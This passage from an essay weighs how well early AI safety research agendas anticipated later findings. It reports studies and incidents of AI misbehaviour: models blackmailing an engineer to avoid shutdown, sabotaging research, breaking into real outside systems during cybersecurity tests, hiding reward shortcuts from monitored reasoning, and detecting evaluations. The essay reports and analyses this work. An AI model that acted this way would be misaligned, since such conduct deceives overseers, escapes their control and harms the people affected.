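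Broad headings are weak evidence of foresight because almost any discovery would fit under them. If a tree's headings cover 90% of what researchers might plausibly discover, three unrelated discoveries would all fit by luck about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A specific item that covers only 5% of the possibilities would match a given discovery by luck 5% of the time, so a match with it is much stronger evidence.

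Emergent misalignment is only a loose match for distributional shift. It qualifies because the model's training examples were about code and the later questions were not. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focused mainly on systems that perform badly on unfamiliar inputs without detecting the problem. It suggested building a speech recognizer that can detect when it is likely to be wrong about a noisy recording or an unfamiliar accent. Someone could have spent years on that project without learning that training on insecure code can make a model hostile.

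One event can also match several headings. In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after testers had told them their surroundings were simulated. This could count as a negative side effect of pursuing the task, a failure of safe exploration, or a case of distributional shift, because the real internet differed from the simulations. A historian who wanted to credit the 2016 list with foresight could choose whichever heading fitted best.

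The list is more accurate in some of its details. One of its ten suggestions for reward hacking was the trip wire, a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved system would not exploit. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable system might recognize the trap and avoid it while misbehaving elsewhere. By 2026, companies routinely gave their models staged opportunities to misbehave and had to consider whether the models detected the test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections on specification gaming, which is close to reward hacking, and on evaluation awareness.

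The largest omission from the five problems is interpretability. *Concrete Problems* mentions transparency near the end, in a list of related problems that includes privacy and fairness. Interpretability later became the largest area of published safety research, and Chris Olah, a joint first author of the paper, became one of the field's best-known researchers. The omission may have been reasonable in a paper about accidents, but a funder who used the five problems as budget headings would have had no heading for interpretability.

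A branch of a tree can look hopeless because of an obstacle that later technology removes, as monitoring did in Hoang's roadmap. Hoang mostly rejected monitoring, arguing that people are easily mistaken or manipulated and that large AI systems process too much data for humans to watch. Hoang was right about the amount of data, since nobody at an AI company could read all of its models' reasoning. But companies could have other models do most of the reading, which Hoang did not consider in the roadmap.

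### Two results that connect branches

An advance can be hard to place on a tree because it shows that work on one branch affects another. Two results from 2026 each showed a connection strong enough to matter for how companies train their models.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the training by reading the reasoning would have seen a great improvement. However, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because the penalty had taught the model, at least in part, to stop talking about them.

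*Concrete Problems* lists reward hacking and scalable oversight as separate items. A team working on reward hacking would naturally penalize shortcuts wherever it could find them, including in the model's reasoning, while a team working on oversight would want to read honest reasoning. In the earlier invented example, penalizing a model's reasoning makes a monitor that reads it work badly, and Google's accident was a real version of this. Google keeps the monitor useful by not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, which means choosing the training method and the monitor together.

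The result is from one accidental run, so it can't show how large the effect would be in another model or with another penalty. But *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* reports a similar result from a deliberate experiment at OpenAI, in which a model penalized for reasoning about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it.

Amodei and colleagues were more optimistic about how training would affect openness. They suggested that a system would have a reason to be open about its work if its reward depended on occasional but reliable human judgements. A robot would gain nothing by hiding a mess under the rug if the inspection was thorough. This works only if the judgements are reliable. The penalty in Google's run responded to what the model wrote, so the model could reduce it just by writing less about shortcuts.

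Anthropic found that Claude and models from other companies sometimes behaved badly in staged dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem largely to a gap in training. Almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the dilemmas the model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task.

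They tried several ways to fix an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often, on average, it misbehaved in three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one.

| Added training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation in situations like the tests | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
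| The same kind of situation, with responses that reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of these reasoned responses | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Training on these conversations worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations like the tests. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each response to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

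A planner working down from "stop AI agents from sabotaging their users" would probably start with examples of agents resisting sabotage, as Anthropic did. The tree would not lead the planner to teach a chatbot to advise someone on an ethical problem, which looks like work on helpfulness or moral philosophy. Christiano's narrow definition of alignment would have excluded such work, as Wei Dai had complained.

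Training on situations like the tests also made the tests less useful for finding remaining problems, because it reduced misbehaviour in them but not in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better in an audit covering a wider range of behaviour. A funder has the same problem with any measure of progress on a single branch, because work aimed directly at the measure can improve the score without bringing the larger goal closer.

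Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on stories about well-behaved AI helped, even though the stories did not involve blackmail. In one experiment, combining such stories with documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

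If this explanation is right, emergent misalignment and the advice result have the same cause. The model appears to learn what kind of character it is from a narrow set of examples, and then to act in character elsewhere. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found some support for this. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with a harmful persona, and reversed the misalignment by training on a few hundred good examples.

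However, a researcher can't rely on good behaviour to spread. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. Some links between branches are therefore strong and others weak, and researchers mostly learn which by experiment. An alignment funder could set aside some money to test each new training method on problems from other branches.

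### A branch with new priorities

The interpretability team's update is also an example of researchers revising a branch. Anthropic's team had long tried to understand neural networks completely by dividing them into components people can interpret and describing how those components work together. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that the team had moved most of its attention to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

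The change came partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text were making good progress. Another reason was that the company needed help explaining incidents such as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, where investigators wanted to know what the model had been thinking.

Monitoring that looks inside the model was also becoming more important. Lindsey noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had reported a similar decline in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra. Written reasoning is less useful for monitoring when it includes less of the model's thinking. Anthropic already uses some of its interpretability tools in monitors, though the team doesn't consider them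 reliable enough to be the main defence.

The marginal value of interpretability therefore depends on how well another method is working. None of the four early maps included a rule for revising priorities when that method becomes more or less effective. The leukaemia virus planners of 1964 wrote down which results would justify moving to the next stage. An alignment funder could likewise agree in advance, for example, to spend more on internal monitoring once models can solve a certain class of problems without visible reasoning.

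Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help AI go well. The change is less likely to have been one manager's preference if two teams reached the same conclusion, although they read each other's work and may both have been reacting to the same disappointing results. Neither change proves that the original goal was a mistake. The older research produced many of the tools and most of the experience that the teams now use, and full understanding may still be possible.

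Early planners were right that looking inside models would be useful, but the research did not produce the complete explanations of neural networks that a funder might have paid for. The branch kept the name "interpretability" throughout, so a reader who compares lists from 2020 and 2027 may overestimate how much the planners foresaw.

### The case for the early maps

A more favourable reading of this history judges the maps by their modest aims rather than as forecasts of the next decade, a standard none of their creators accepted. Mallah's map was for a brainstorming session, Hoang called much of the roadmap speculative, and Amodei and colleagues wanted to interest machine learning researchers in problems they could work on immediately. Christiano's slide explained his own research. Nobody attached weights to the branches or promised that the lists were complete.

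Their mistakes could also have misdirected only a little money. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that total spending on AI safety roughly doubled in 2015, to $3.3 million. The first large set of research grants came before any of the four maps. According to *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams to receive about $7 million in total, an average of $190,000 each. At that scale, most decisions are about which capable people are available, and a detailed plan adds little.

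Donors didn't necessarily think in subproblems either. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, a long guide for donors, reviewed a year's research one organization at a time, with chapters on groups such as MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A donor who follows a guide like this funds a team, which can change its subject when it learns something. The early maps offer almost no evidence on whether funding by subproblem helps or hurts, because funders hardly tried it. That has begun to change with longer lists and larger calls for proposals.

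Several of the main branches have also lasted. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used robustness, interpretability and reward learning as its three areas. In 2023, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* listed the company's favoured directions as scaling supervision, interpretability, process-oriented learning, and understanding how AI systems learn and generalize. In late 2026, the company's *Alignment* page divided its alignment team's work into alignment training, and evaluation and oversight. Someone who started on scalable oversight in 2016 would have had useful work throughout this period.

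The headings lasted partly because they are broad, which also makes them easy to count as correct predictions. They may also have lasted because the people who wrote them were in a position to keep them in use. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic, Schulman helped found OpenAI, and Christiano ran a team there. Olah also contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*. A funder may not mind this, since a plan that attracts people who then carry it out is valuable. But the fact that the headings lasted is weaker evidence that a committee could write an equally good plan for other people to follow.

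The comparison also starts from advances that succeeded, so it has the same bias as tracing studies. It doesn't show how many of the items on the early maps led nowhere. *Concrete Problems* alone suggested ten approaches to reward hacking and five to side effects. A fair test would track how much work each one received and whether it produced something that companies used. Penalties on a system's impact on its surroundings, for example, attracted some research but have had much less practical influence than learning from preferences.

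Ten years may also be too short to judge the more theoretical branches. If alignment followed the 20-to-30-year lag found in TRACES, the work on decision theory and logical uncertainty in Mallah's 2017 map would have its greatest effect between 2037 and 2047. A funder who expects very capable AI much sooner has a reason to prefer other branches, but can't yet conclude that the theoretical ones failed.
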